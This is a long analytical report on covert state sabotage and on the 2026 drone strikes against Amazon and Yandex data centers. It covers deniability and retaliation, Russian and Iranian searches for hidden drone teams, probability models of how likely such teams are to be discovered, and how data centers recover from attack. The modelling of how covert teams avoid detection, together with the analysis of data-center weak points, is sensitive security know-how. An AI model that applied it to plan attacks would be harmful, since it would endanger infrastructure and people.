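### When deniability prevents retaliation

Two attacks attributed to Libya suggest that a state is more likely to face military retaliation if it is blamed quickly. In April 1986, a bomb in a West Berlin nightclub killed three people, two of them American soldiers. The United States had intercepted Libyan messages about the attack and bombed Libya ten days later. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and 270 people died. Investigators first suspected a Palestinian group with ties to Iran and Syria, and American and British prosecutors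 took almost three years to charge two Libyans. No country bombed Libya in response, but it was under UN sanctions for years and eventually agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion in compensation.

The attack that killed ninety times as many people therefore brought the milder military response. The delay cannot explain all of this, because world politics had also changed by 1991. But it's much harder to order an air raid three years after an attack, when anger has cooled and the case is in the courts. Deniability that lasts only a few months may be enough to get an attacker past the period when retaliation is most likely.

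Leaving sabotage unclaimed works best when the victim has several plausible suspects and no captured agents. After the *Rainbow Warrior* bombing, New Zealand police caught two of the French agents within days, and France admitted responsibility about ten weeks later. It also helps if the victim has reasons to avoid a fight, as Germany did with Ukraine and NATO governments did with a nuclear-armed Russia. A victim that already wants to strike back may act on much weaker evidence.

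The size of an attack affects how easily the victim can identify the culprit and how it responds. A small fire may look like an accident, and the police may treat it as an ordinary crime. The government can keep quiet about it or limit its response to closing a consulate. After a disaster, the victim will assign far more people to finding the culprit, its allies will share more intelligence, and its voters will expect it to act. A large attack also takes more skill, money and people, which shortens the list of suspects.

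The chance that a victim retaliates is roughly the chance that it becomes convinced who was responsible, multiplied by the chance that it then strikes back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a victim has an 80% chance of identifying the state behind a warehouse fire and a 5% chance of then retaliating, for an overall risk of 4%. If sabotage caused a cargo plane to crash on a city, the figures might be 95% and 60%, for a risk of 57%. Even if better secrecy cut the chance of identification to 50%, the risk after the crash would still be 30%, more than seven times the risk after the warehouse fire.

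A delayed flight may be all that kept the people behind the parcels from that much larger risk. They could not control the scale of the attack once the parcels were in the post, and Russia's denials would have counted for much less if the Leipzig parcel had burned in the air. A state that destroyed a rival's largest data centers would take the same kind of risk deliberately. Only a few governments would have both the motive and the means, and the victim would have a strong reason to find out which one was responsible.

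## Searching for hidden weapons in Russia and Iran

Russia and Iran have spent a year and a half looking for more weapons like those used in the surprise attacks of June 2025. Nobody has publicly confirmed another attack on a similar scale launched from inside either country. The searches may be part of the reason, but Ukraine and Israel also seem to have found easier ways to hit the same kinds of targets.

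### Trucks and freight

Russian police began stopping trucks in large numbers the day after Operation Spiderweb. Residents of the Irkutsk region, where Ukraine had hit the Belaya bomber base, reported traffic jams several kilometers long, according to Militarnyi's *Truck Drivers Share Their Role in Operation Spider’s Web*. Charter97 (2025), a Belarusian opposition site that relied partly on a Telegram channel, reported that police on the highways around Moscow later searched every truck, even small delivery vans.

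Some regions later turned trucks away. Since June 28, 2026, police have turned back trucks on the main highway into the Murmansk region, home of the Olenya base, and have searched vehicles near Kandalaksha. Officials called the searches routine, but a local news outlet linked them to protecting military sites, The Insider's *Russia tightens security along the Finnish border* reported. In July, the Siberian city of Kemerovo banned trucks that were only passing through, and war veterans joined the police in enforcing the ban, according to Meduza's *Russia to deploy war veterans to screen trucks entering city* (2026). The governor cited the risk of drone strikes, but he also complained about pollution and road damage, so he may have wanted the trucks gone anyway.

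Russia also tightened its rules on goods that arrive by road from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Since June 1, 2026, a system called SPOT has required importers to register each delivery at least two days ahead and name everyone involved in the deal. The American research group Jamestown thought Spiderweb might be the main reason for SPOT. But cguarant.ru's *First day of SPOT* (2026) reports that a deputy finance minister and senior tax officials were among the officials who toured the border posts on the first day. Their presence suggests that the government cared at least as much about unpaid taxes. Jamestown cited experts who expected SPOT to raise the price of imported goods by 30–50% by the end of the year. It also pointed out that Russian arms makers get Western components through the same countries, so the new controls may hurt Russia's own army.

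### Switching off the mobile internet

Mobile internet shutdowns have affected far more Russians. Officials say Ukrainian drones can use mobile networks to navigate or to stay in touch with their pilots. Russia had 655 shutdowns of internet or telephone service in June 2025, while the world had 296 in all of 2024, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Going dark* (2025). The two counts may use different methods, but the increase is very large.

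The research group Top10VPN estimated that Russia's internet outages in 2025 lasted 37,166 hours and cost $11.9 billion, as The Moscow Times (2026) reported. That is more than Ukraine's $7 billion estimate for the aircraft it hit in Spiderweb. Most of the cost has little to do with hidden drones, because Russia routinely cuts the network when long-range drones are approaching from Ukraine. But if fear of another Spiderweb accounted for a fifth of the cost, that would be about $2.4 billion, more than the lower estimate of $2 billion for the aircraft.

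In March 2026, mobile internet failed in central Moscow for nearly three weeks. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) put the cost to local businesses at up to 1 billion roubles a day. The Insider's *They destroyed all of Moscow’s competitive advantages* gives a consistent estimate of 3 to 5 billion roubles for the first five days. A clothing store near the Kremlin could take only cash, and one taxi service lost 10–30% of its orders. Some parking barriers stayed open permanently because they needed the internet to work. Sarkis Darbinyan, a Russian internet lawyer, linked the shutdown to the arrest of a man in the Vladimir region who had allegedly been preparing drone attacks on military aircraft for Ukraine. He thought the authorities were "very afraid" of a second Spiderweb.

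The restrictions have since become routine. State companies have gone back to landlines, according to Euronews' *Russia's internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026). A local news site reported that on November 30, 2026, the governor of the Tyumen region in western Siberia told residents that the limits, in place there since autumn 2025, were a forced measure to protect factories and infrastructure (Romanov, 2026).

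It is hard to tell how much the shutdowns protect Russia. Darbinyan thinks they prevent some attacks, but he says in *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (Antoniuk, 2026) that the number of attacks had risen over two years of shutdowns. Ukraine might have attacked even more without them, so the rise does not prove that they failed. Bob Tollast, a land warfare expert quoted in RUSI's *Russians feel strain of Putin's war with mobile internet shutdowns* (2026), called them "quite a desperate tactic" and noted that many drones have other ways to navigate.

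The shutdowns can also lead to deaths. When Ukrainian drones hit a factory in Izhevsk in 2025, no siren sounded and residents could not get warnings on Telegram. The attack killed three people and injured 35.

Drones are also a convenient excuse for shutting down the internet. OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) describes the shutdowns as part of a longer campaign to control the internet, which includes disrupting Telegram. Officials say the shutdowns are also meant to stop Ukraine from recruiting saboteurs online. But a law Putin signed in February 2026 allows the state to cut off access even without an external threat, according to Darbinyan, and that is hard to explain by drones alone.

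### Plots that the FSB says it stopped

Between July 10 and July 14, 2026, the FSB announced that it had foiled attacks on three air bases and a site near Moscow.

The first target was an airfield at Rostov. According to the FSB statement in Meduza's *FSB says Ukraine’s military intelligence planned drone attack on Russian military airfield* (2026), the man Ukrainian military intelligence had hired for the attack collected 20% of his fee in advance, then reported the plan to the authorities.

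Three days later, the FSB said it had arrested people who were preparing to attack Shagol, near Chelyabinsk, and Ukrainka, the Far Eastern base that escaped attack in 2025 when the truck carrying the drones caught fire. The Moscow Times' *FSB Claims It Foiled Ukrainian Attacks on Military Air Bases* (2026) noted the resemblance to Spiderweb. Egorov (2026) reported in the state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* that officers had followed the agents across the country and arrested them only after they had assembled the drones.

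Then the FSB reported finding 35 drones in a hangar near Moscow. It said that the man who had rented the hangar died in a shootout, and that a Ukrainian rapper living in the United States had helped organize the planned attack. The rapper replied on Instagram with an obscenity, according to Meduza's *Russia’s FSB says it foiled a 35-drone attack near Moscow* (2026). Sputnik's *FSB Shuts Down Ukrainian Drone Plot Targeting Voronezh Military Airfield* (2026) reports that in October the FSB claimed to have stopped another attack, on an airfield in Voronezh.

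No outsider has verified these accounts, and the FSB has an obvious reason to publicize successes after its failure in 2025. It also held Spiderweb's truck drivers for more than fifteen months before a court released them for lack of evidence. The FSB had made a similar announcement in May 2023, when it said it had foiled a drone attack on a radar plane at Ivanovo, The Jerusalem Post reported. Two years later, Ukrainian drones landed on two radar planes at that base.

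Still, some of the plots were probably real. Ukraine had promised to strike again and had failed to hit Ukrainka the first time. It is also very believable that a man hired for such a plot would take the advance and then go to the police.

### Arrests and executions in Iran

A spokesman for Iran's police said they arrested 21,000 suspects during the twelve-day war of June 2025, after a surge in calls from the public. He put the number of suspected spies at 261. Israel's attack teams had at most 168 members, according to figures Israeli officials gave ProPublica. Even if Iran had caught all of them, they would have been less than 1% of the people arrested. Mossad's former chief has said the agency wanted this kind of confusion.

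In mid-June 2025, police also reported seizing more than 200 kg of explosives and equipment for 23 drones just south of Tehran. That claim is plausible because Israeli officials described a secret drone base near the capital. Iranian media reported that the security forces had found more than 10,000 small drones in Tehran, which is very hard to believe unless the total included ordinary camera drones.

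Iran's parliament passed a harsher espionage law within weeks, and a revised version took effect in October 2025. It allows the death penalty for almost any intelligence or operational help to Israel or the United States, and prison for using satellite internet terminals such as Starlink. EurAsian Times (2026) writes that Iran executed dozens of suspected spies. Rights groups had counted around ten by the autumn of 2025.

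Several of the men Iran hanged that summer had been in prison since 2023 or 2024, so they could not have helped launch the attacks in June 2025. One of them was Babak Shahbazi, who installed industrial cooling equipment. Activists said interrogators tortured him into a false confession after he wrote to President Zelensky offering to fight for Ukraine.

An Iranian court acquitted at least one suspect, Lennart Monterlos, a French-German teenager whom police had arrested in June 2025 while he was cycling across the country. Israel certainly had agents in Iran, but the public evidence gives little reason to think that most of the people Iran arrested or hanged were among them.

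### What Ukraine and Israel did instead

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to ISW's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, February 28, 2026* (2026). On March 11, drones struck checkpoints of the Basij, a paramilitary force, in Tehran, Karaj and Shiraz. In *Daily updates on the conflict unfolding in Iran and the wider region*, ACLED thought the aim was to make it harder for the state to contain unrest.

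Israel's military said that its air force had carried out the strikes on Basij checkpoints in Tehran, according to AFP's *Israel says struck checkpoints of Iran paramilitary force Basij in Tehran* (2026). Sources told Iran International (2026) that the drones came from a flying "mother launcher". The strikes had at first looked like another launch from inside Iran. The Jerusalem Post (2026) noted that an unnamed Iranian official blamed Mossad and "monarchist groups" but gave no evidence. The Israeli version is more convincing, because a state that can fly drones to Tehran has little reason to smuggle them there.

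Iranian officials also claimed in March that Israel was launching drones from warehouses inside Iran at Azerbaijan and Turkey to turn them against Iran. EurAsian Times attributes further details to two Iranian sources. Iran had a strong motive to disown any drones that hit friendly countries, so these accounts are weak evidence that the warehouses existed.

Ukraine has continued to attack parked aircraft, but apparently with drones launched from its own territory. The SBU claimed to have struck at least 15 aircraft on airfields in 2025, according to *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In “Greatest Hits” Video* (Newdick, 2026). That figure must exclude Spiderweb, for which the SBU claimed 41. In *Tankers, strategic bomber, oil depots and military facilities* (2026), the SBU, which calls itself the SSU in English, said that long-range drones had flown about 800 km to the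 Engels air base and destroyed a Tu-95MS bomber.

In the summer of 2026, Ukrainian drones also hit Russia's largest oil refinery, at Omsk, some 2,500 km from Ukraine. The drones probably flew from Ukraine. If so, Ukraine no longer needs to smuggle drones into Russia to hit Olenya, which is 1,900 km away. Ukrainka and Belaya are still much farther away, which makes the FSB's claim about Ukrainka more plausible.

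Outside these wars, the closest case is the single drone that failed to explode at Leipzig/Halle Airport in August 2026.

### How the risk grows with teams and time

An attacker that wants to hit many places at once needs many teams, and each team gives the defender another chance to find something. Suppose each team has the same independent chance *p* of being discovered in any month. The chance that all *n* teams stay hidden for *m* months is (1 − *p*)ⁿᵐ. The table uses an invented *p* of 1%.

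| Teams | All hidden after 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 89% | 79% |
| 5 | 86% | 55% | 30% |
| 30 | 40% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

If the attacker had thirty teams, the defender would find the first one in less than four months on average. The number of data centers the attacker had to hit would therefore matter a lot.

On average, about 27 of the thirty teams would still be hidden after a year, since each has an 89% chance of lasting that long. The attacker could use these teams unless the first discovery led the police to them. It often would, because a captured member may talk, and police who know what they are looking for will search every similar place. In July 1954, for example, a firebomb went off early in the pocket of a member of an Israeli sabotage ring in Egypt, and police soon arrested most of the network.

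Assuming that each team's risk is independent can make the odds look too good. A larger network has to recruit less carefully and move more freight, which raises the risk for every team in it. News of one plot has the same effect, even if a different country was behind it.

Assuming that each team has an independent risk of being caught can make the attacker's odds look too bad. Spiderweb's five trucks all belonged to one company, so they were closer to one team than to five. This left fewer separate secrets for Russia to discover, although one policeman inspecting the warehouse could have ended the whole operation. The attacker also doesn't know how good the defender is. If the monthly risk is equally likely to be zero for every team or 2% for every team, the average is still 1%, but thirty teams have about a 50% chance of all going undetected for a year, instead of the 3% chance they would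 have if the risk were known to be 1%.

A team that has finished moving its people and goods may also be fairly safe until it has to move again, so a long wait may be less risky than the formula implies.

Israel's 28 teams are the best real test. If each had spent three months in Iran with a 1% risk of being discovered each month, there would have been a 43% chance that all of them stayed hidden. Their success is therefore consistent with a monthly risk of 1% or one much lower. One operation is too little evidence to distinguish between these risks, especially when nobody outside Mossad knows how long the teams waited or whether Iran caught any of them beforehand.

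### What a discovery costs

Police who find a hidden team may capture people who know who sent it, a risk the attacker doesn't run when air defenses shoot down a missile. Egypt hanged two members of Israel's 1954 ring, and Israel's defense minister resigned over the affair. A failed attempt can also make the next one harder. Britain's failed glider raid on Vemork brought hundreds of German guards to the area, and the next team had to get past them.

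The attacker may also not know that the defender has found anything. If the FSB did follow Ukraine's agents across Russia until they had assembled their drones, Kyiv may have believed until the last day that the attack was ready. A government that relied on hidden weapons in a crisis could make the same mistake with much more at stake. It might refuse a compromise because it thought it could cripple its rival, even though the rival's police were already watching the weapons.

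A failed plot changes little politically for Ukraine, because Russia is already bombing its cities. If a state at peace were caught preparing such an attack, it would cause a crisis and gain nothing militarily. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly moved nuclear missiles to Cuba, and American spy planes found them before they were all ready. The discovery brought the two countries closer to nuclear war than ever before, and the Soviet Union had to remove the missiles. Explosive drones in a warehouse outside Washington or Beijing would be far less destructive, but they would be on the victim's own soil. The victim would have to assume there were more, and might strike first.

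Peacetime police do not search every truck, so the monthly risk of discovery might be much lower than it is in Russia today. But a peacetime attacker may have to wait for years. If each of five teams faces a 0.2% risk a month for five years, the chance that all five stay hidden is about 55%, the same as if each faced a 1% risk a month for one year.

A country can keep missiles on its own territory for decades. The United States has kept Minuteman III missiles in silos since 1970, and Russia knows where the silos are but doesn't treat them as an act of war. A government can test and replace such missiles, and it can wait until the last minute to decide whether to use them. A team hidden abroad has to stay secret every day, even when its government has no intention of attacking, and it takes a further risk when it leaves.

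## What drones did to Amazon and Yandex data centers in 2026

Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Persian Gulf in March 2026, and Ukrainian drones struck three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's biggest internet company, in October. These attacks are the best evidence so far of how well data centers withstand drones, but they were not covert. Both attackers apparently sent long-range drones across a border, with much larger warheads than those used in Operation Spiderweb, and both could send more the following night. A covert attacker with small drones would probably do less damage.

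### Bigger warheads, launched from abroad

The drones that hit Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were Shaheds, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. A Shahed carries a 40 to 90 kg warhead, while each Spiderweb drone carried a little over 3 kg of explosive. The 117 Spiderweb drones together carried roughly 350 kg, about as much as four to nine Shaheds.

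RUSI treats the attack as part of Iran's wider bombardment of the Gulf states, and nobody seems to have suggested that the drones took off inside the UAE. Iran had little reason to smuggle them in, because the UAE and Bahrain lie just across the Gulf, well within a Shahed's range.

Ukraine probably launched its drones from its own territory too. Russia's defense ministry reported intercepting 399 drones over 18 regions and Crimea on the night of the first Yandex strike, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026). That number suggests a large attack from across the border. All three Yandex sites are in central Russia, well within the usual reach of Ukraine's long-range drones. It is unclear which type Ukraine used, but its common long-range drones carry warheads of tens of kilograms.

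Neither Amazon nor Yandex has said how many drones hit each site, so outsiders cannot work out how much damage one drone did or how many smaller drones would be needed to do the same damage.

### Iran's attack on Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents computing power and storage to companies and governments. Early on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE. Another drone came down near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Stack, a technology news site, thought this was the first physical attack on a data center run by a giant cloud company.

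AWS first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Nearly 36 hours after first reporting trouble, it confirmed that the objects were drones. It listed structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from putting out fires. The company declined to answer The Stack's questions, so most public information about the damage comes from the AWS status page.

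The outage affected businesses, financial institutions and government bodies, The National (2026) reported. Tom's Hardware named three large UAE banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride and delivery service, among those affected. People could not use one Abu Dhabi bank's mobile app. The disruption stayed mostly within the region. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) contrasted it with earlier AWS software failures that had disrupted services worldwide.

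Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. RUSI thought Iran very probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used these sites. It suggested that Iran also wanted to frighten off investors, disrupt daily life and learn how much its enemies depended on commercial data centers. The attacks were a poor way to hurt the US military, because cloud customers can often move their work to another country.

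### Why the nearby backup sites could not cope

AWS groups its data centers into 39 regions, three of them in the Middle East. Each region has at least three "availability zones", separate sites or groups of sites that back each other up. The zones are some distance apart but within 100 km of each other, so that data can travel between them almost instantly.

This arrangement deals well with a fire or a power cut. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that Amazon could lose one data center without much trouble, but that losing several could leave too little capacity for all the work.

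Iran hit two of AWS's three data center zones in the UAE. The third kept running and took over some of their work, according to DroneXL (2026), a news site about drones. It could not take over everything, and days later AWS was still limiting how many new virtual machines customers could start. AWS had first told customers to use the undamaged zone, but by March 2 it was telling them to move their workloads out of the region.

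Many customers had followed the standard advice to keep copies in more than one zone. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that these plans failed when two zones were lost at once, because they were designed for a local accident. Separating zones by up to 100 km keeps a fire from spreading between them, but it gives little protection against drones that can fly ten times as far.

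### What Amazon could not recover

On September 15, more than six months after the attack, AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain. The company said most customers had resumed operations in other regions by using backups or copying data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

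The damage was worse in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that it affected several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed even its multi-zone services to survive. A customer who kept copies in several zones could therefore have lost all of them if every zone was in Bahrain.

The March 1 attack probably did not cause all of that loss. *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (Capacity, 2026), published on March 24, reports that AWS confirmed a second disruption in Bahrain, linked to nearby drones. Around April 1, an Iranian strike reportedly damaged AWS's operations there again. Bahrain's interior ministry said crews were fighting a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, but did not name the company (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026). The September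 losses are therefore better evidence of what repeated attacks can do than of what one drone can do by landing near a building.

Recovery in the other two UAE zones, including the one that had kept running in March, was still incomplete in September, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. Some of that zone's services may have depended on the damaged zones, but AWS has not explained this in detail.

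AWS said it was replacing the damaged equipment and would give an update "in the coming months". A lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay, since Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. AWS may have been in no hurry, since most of its customers had moved and Iran might attack again. In October, Iran's security chief threatened the region's data centers if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

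### Russia and Ukraine attack each other's data centers

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers on September 23, 2026. Within about two weeks it had damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, some of them more than once, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). The Moscow Times reported that the attacks in Kyiv caused widespread internet blackouts. Russia called the campaign a "mandatory digital detox", and its defense ministry said the sites handled intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces.

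Much less information is public about how Ukraine's data centers recovered than about Amazon's or Yandex's, so we can learn little from these strikes about how quickly a data center can recover. But they show that Russia could hit a whole city's data centers within two weeks, which would be extremely difficult for a covert network.

Ukraine struck Yandex sites three times in four days. The first strike, on October 8, started a fire at a data center in Sasovo, a town in the Ryazan region, but injured nobody. The data center shares the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies defense companies, so the intended target was unclear at first. Ukrainian drones then hit Yandex sites in Kaluga on October 9 and near Vladimir on October 11, which removed most of the doubt that Yandex was the target. Meduza (2026) reported that Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russia's attacks.

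Sasovo and Vladimir stopped completely. Kaluga lost several of its modules, and the rest of the site kept working.

Russians could not order taxis or food, read their email or access money held in Yandex's payment service. One user complained that this left them with no money for food. The failures spread to banks, retailers, news sites and an app that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar, because many companies rent space on Yandex's servers. Users in at least six other countries also had problems.

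Yandex had six data centers and regularly practiced switching one off and moving its work to the others. Ukraine hit three of them, and after the third strike Eldar Murtazin, a Russian technology analyst, said the company had "run out of spare capacity". Like Amazon, Yandex had planned for one accident at a time, as nearly everybody did before 2026.

### Two months of recovery

Yandex's main consumer services began to return within days. By October 10 the company was gradually restoring search, maps, taxis and email, but the next strike set it back. On October 12 its cloud business was still in emergency mode and was sending customers to its competitors.

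Yandex Disk, which stores users' photographs and files, took much longer to restore. By October 28 they could reach 96% of the stored data, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 96% данных на «Диске»* (2026). On November 19, six weeks after the first strike, the figure was 99.55% and all the main functions were working again, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026). On December 2 the newspaper *Vedomosti* reported a figure of 99.99%.

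Business customers did worse. Yandex restored 97.16% of the data in its cloud and said on November 10 that the other 2.84% could not be recovered, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Meduza estimated the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex blamed severe damage to equipment and the customers' lack of backups, and said those who had used its backup tools lost nothing. By then the company had withdrawn its revenue forecast for the year.

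These percentages all come from Yandex, which wants to reassure its customers. But customers know whether they can open their own files, so it would be hard for the company to exaggerate much.

Restoring the buildings and servers will take longer than restoring the data. A source in the Russian IT industry told *Kommersant* that new equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Others in the market thought it nearly impossible to get large numbers of servers before the end of 2026. If the six-month estimate was right, Yandex should have its equipment by about April 2027.

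Many news outlets repeated that estimate, but it comes from one newspaper article published the day after the third strike, when Yandex could not say how long repairs would take. It covers only the delivery of equipment, which Yandex still has to install, and the buildings still need repairs.

### The supercomputers survived

Yandex uses three supercomputers to train AI models, among other things. All three were in the two data centers that stopped completely, with Chervonenkis and Lyapunov in Sasovo and Galushkin in Vladimir.

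On October 16, the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set Russian AI back, because the supercomputers run on American Nvidia A100 chips that Russia would struggle to replace. Ten days later, Yandex announced that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). They were not yet running again, but the company said they would resume training language models when they restarted.

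No outsider has confirmed Yandex's claim, and the company had good reason to play down its losses. But the claim is believable, because fire, water or a power cut can shut down a data center while much of the equipment inside still works. Yandex also admitted to permanent data loss two weeks later, which it would surely have preferred to hide.

If Yandex is right, Ukraine shut down two whole buildings but destroyed none of the company's main AI computers. The attacks put those computers out of use for at least 15 days in Vladimir and 18 in Sasovo. An outage that long sets back anyone training a model, though far less than losing the machines would.

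Yandex moved its most valuable computers in less than three weeks, so an attacker that needs a second strike to destroy a data center may find the most valuable equipment gone. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that data centers, unlike bombers, cannot move when threatened, but this is true only of the buildings.

### Interrupted service, lost data and destroyed compute

News reports tend to treat an outage, lost files and wrecked machines as one disaster. For an AI developer they differ a great deal.

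| Loss | Amazon in the Gulf | Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted service | Days or weeks for customers that moved, with the sites still not fully restored after six months | Main consumer services partly back within days, all main Disk functions after six weeks |
| Lost data | Everything stored only in one UAE zone or only in Bahrain | 2.84% of cloud customers' data |
| Destroyed compute | Amount unknown, replacement under way in September | Amount unknown, up to six months for deliveries, supercomputers reportedly intact |

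An interruption costs a developer money and annoys its customers. If the site was serving finished models to users, the developer can move that work to any other site with suitable spare chips. If it was training a new model, the work stops until the chips are running again. Developers save progress regularly during training, so they should lose only the work done since the last saved copy, if that copy was stored elsewhere.

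Data is very important to a developer, but it is easy to protect. The most valuable file is the finished model. A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Yandex's customers lost about 50,000 times that much data. Training data takes up more room than the model, but a developer can still copy it to another continent.

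Losing compute matters most because chips can't be backed up. A developer that loses 100,000 chips has to buy replacements, wait for them to arrive and find a building with enough power to run them. How far this would set back the developer's whole AI program depends on how much other compute it has.

The evidence is weakest on how much compute the attacks destroyed. Neither company has said how many servers it lost. Both companies permanently lost data, so the attacks ruined at least some storage equipment, but we can't infer from this how many processors burned. The only specific public information about AI hardware is that Yandex's supercomputers survived.

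Drones with warheads of tens of kilograms were very effective at interrupting service and fairly effective at destroying data that had no backup, but nobody has shown that they destroyed much AI compute. Small drones launched from nearby might also interrupt service, since even a near miss disrupted Amazon's site in Bahrain. But because much heavier drones apparently didn't destroy much AI compute, it would be rash to assume that small ones could.

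### Why Russia's recovery is a poor guide

Russia cannot openly buy the best AI chips, because Western countries have restricted sales since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and later fell out of the top hundred, partly because sanctions made upgrades difficult. It uses A100 chips, a model released in 2020. Yandex must buy replacements through several channels, including foreign ones, and *Kommersant*'s sources called the market the most expensive in years.

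An American company would not face these difficulties with sanctions. It could order new chips directly from the American firms that design them, and a large company could also move chips from other sites or delay a less urgent project. China is somewhere between Russia and the United States. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but China makes its own and has far more data centers than Russia.

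On this reasoning, an American or Chinese company should recover faster than Yandex, but it would face some of the same difficulties. A consultant quoted in Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026) pointed to a worldwide shortage of computing power, especially AI chips. Sanctions make that shortage worse for Russia, but a company in Texas would also have to wait its turn or persuade its suppliers to put it first.

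Yandex's chips would also be easier to move than those of a leading American developer. Its three supercomputers contain a few thousand chips, which fit easily into another building. The biggest American sites hold hundreds of thousands of newer chips and use as much electricity as a city. If an attack made one of those buildings unusable, most of the chips might survive, but there might be no other building with enough space and power for them.

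How quickly a company recovers depends on how badly it needs the site as well as on what it can buy. Amazon is hardly a better guide, even though it is American and rich, because it lost ordinary cloud sites in a war zone that its customers were eager to leave. Yandex restored nearly all its users' files within two months, despite the sanctions, because it had nowhere else to send them.

### Spreading computers over more sites

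Yandex is spreading its cloud across new, independent sites in Russia's regions, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* noted that Yandex is not disclosing their locations.

To keep everything running after losing *k* of its *n* equal sites, a company mainly has to pay for spare capacity. The remaining *n* − *k* sites must be able to do all the work, so the company needs *n*/(*n* − *k*) times as much equipment as the work itself requires.

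| Sites | Sites it can lose | Equipment needed, compared with no spare |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 2 | 3 times |
| 6 | 1 | 1.2 times |
| 6 | 3 | 2 times |

Yandex's drills assumed the loss of one site in six, which requires 20% more equipment than the work needs. To withstand the damage Ukraine actually did, it would have needed about twice as much equipment as it used, or somewhat less because part of Kaluga kept running. Amazon would have needed three times as much in the UAE. Few companies would pay for that much spare equipment before an attack, and with AI chips so scarce, it would leave many very expensive machines idle.

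Having more sites helps, since a company with twenty could lose three and need only about 18% extra capacity at the rest. But AI training is hard to spread across sites because the chips working on one model exchange data constantly, and long distances between them make training slower and more complicated. Chapple also described the big cloud companies' data centers as hard to hide, and the largest AI sites are even harder to hide.

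Moving work abroad solves the problem of distance. RUSI cites Ukraine, which expanded its digital public services throughout Russia's attacks, and Estonia, which keeps copies of important state data in another country. But a government that relies on this needs laws that allow it and host countries willing to house its vital services. RUSI also found that most governments don't know in enough detail which of their critical services depend on which data centers. If an enemy is attacking American companies in particular, moving from one American company's site to another may not help much.

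### Backups

Backups were the clearest success in both cases. Yandex customers who used them lost nothing, and Amazon customers used them to start again elsewhere. Customers usually have to arrange their own backups, as TeleGeography points out, and some evidently had not done so. Yandex has since turned backups on by default.

Keeping a full second copy of data roughly doubles the cost of storage, which is cheap compared with losing the data. The copy has to be far away, as customers in Bahrain learned. Laws that require some data to stay within a country can make a distant copy impossible, especially if the country is small.

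AI developers have another reason to hesitate to make extra copies of a valuable model, since each is one more that a rival could steal. A developer that fears spies more than drones may reasonably keep fewer copies, but it should have at least one in a different region.

### Walls and underground sites

Data centers already have guards, fences, cameras and alarms, but Chan reported that these are meant to keep out intruders, not to stop missiles. Stronger buildings would help more, but the area to protect is large. Data centers have averaged about 100,000 square feet, and the original plans for Stargate, an AI campus in the UAE, covered ten square miles.

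A strong roof over ten square miles would be too expensive to build. The UAE is reportedly reviewing the Stargate plan, and by September it was considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A site as deep as Iran's plant at Fordow would presumably be safe from drones. But digging is expensive and takes years, and few AI companies will want to wait that long. It also doesn't protect the many sites that already exist.

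Hardening a data center looks more worthwhile against drones launched from inside the country than against long-range strikes. Poznansky and Sand suggested that a barrier that cannot stop a Shahed may well stop an FPV drone. A company might therefore protect the most important parts of its site at a reasonable cost, even if it could not protect them against a state that attacked openly.

### Guards against drones

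Other Russian data center operators started buying anti-drone equipment within days of the Yandex strikes. *Kommersant*'s sources expected customers to pay for it through higher prices, but gave no figures. Yandex had already raised some of its cloud prices by more than 16% over two years because of equipment costs, so customers may resist another increase.

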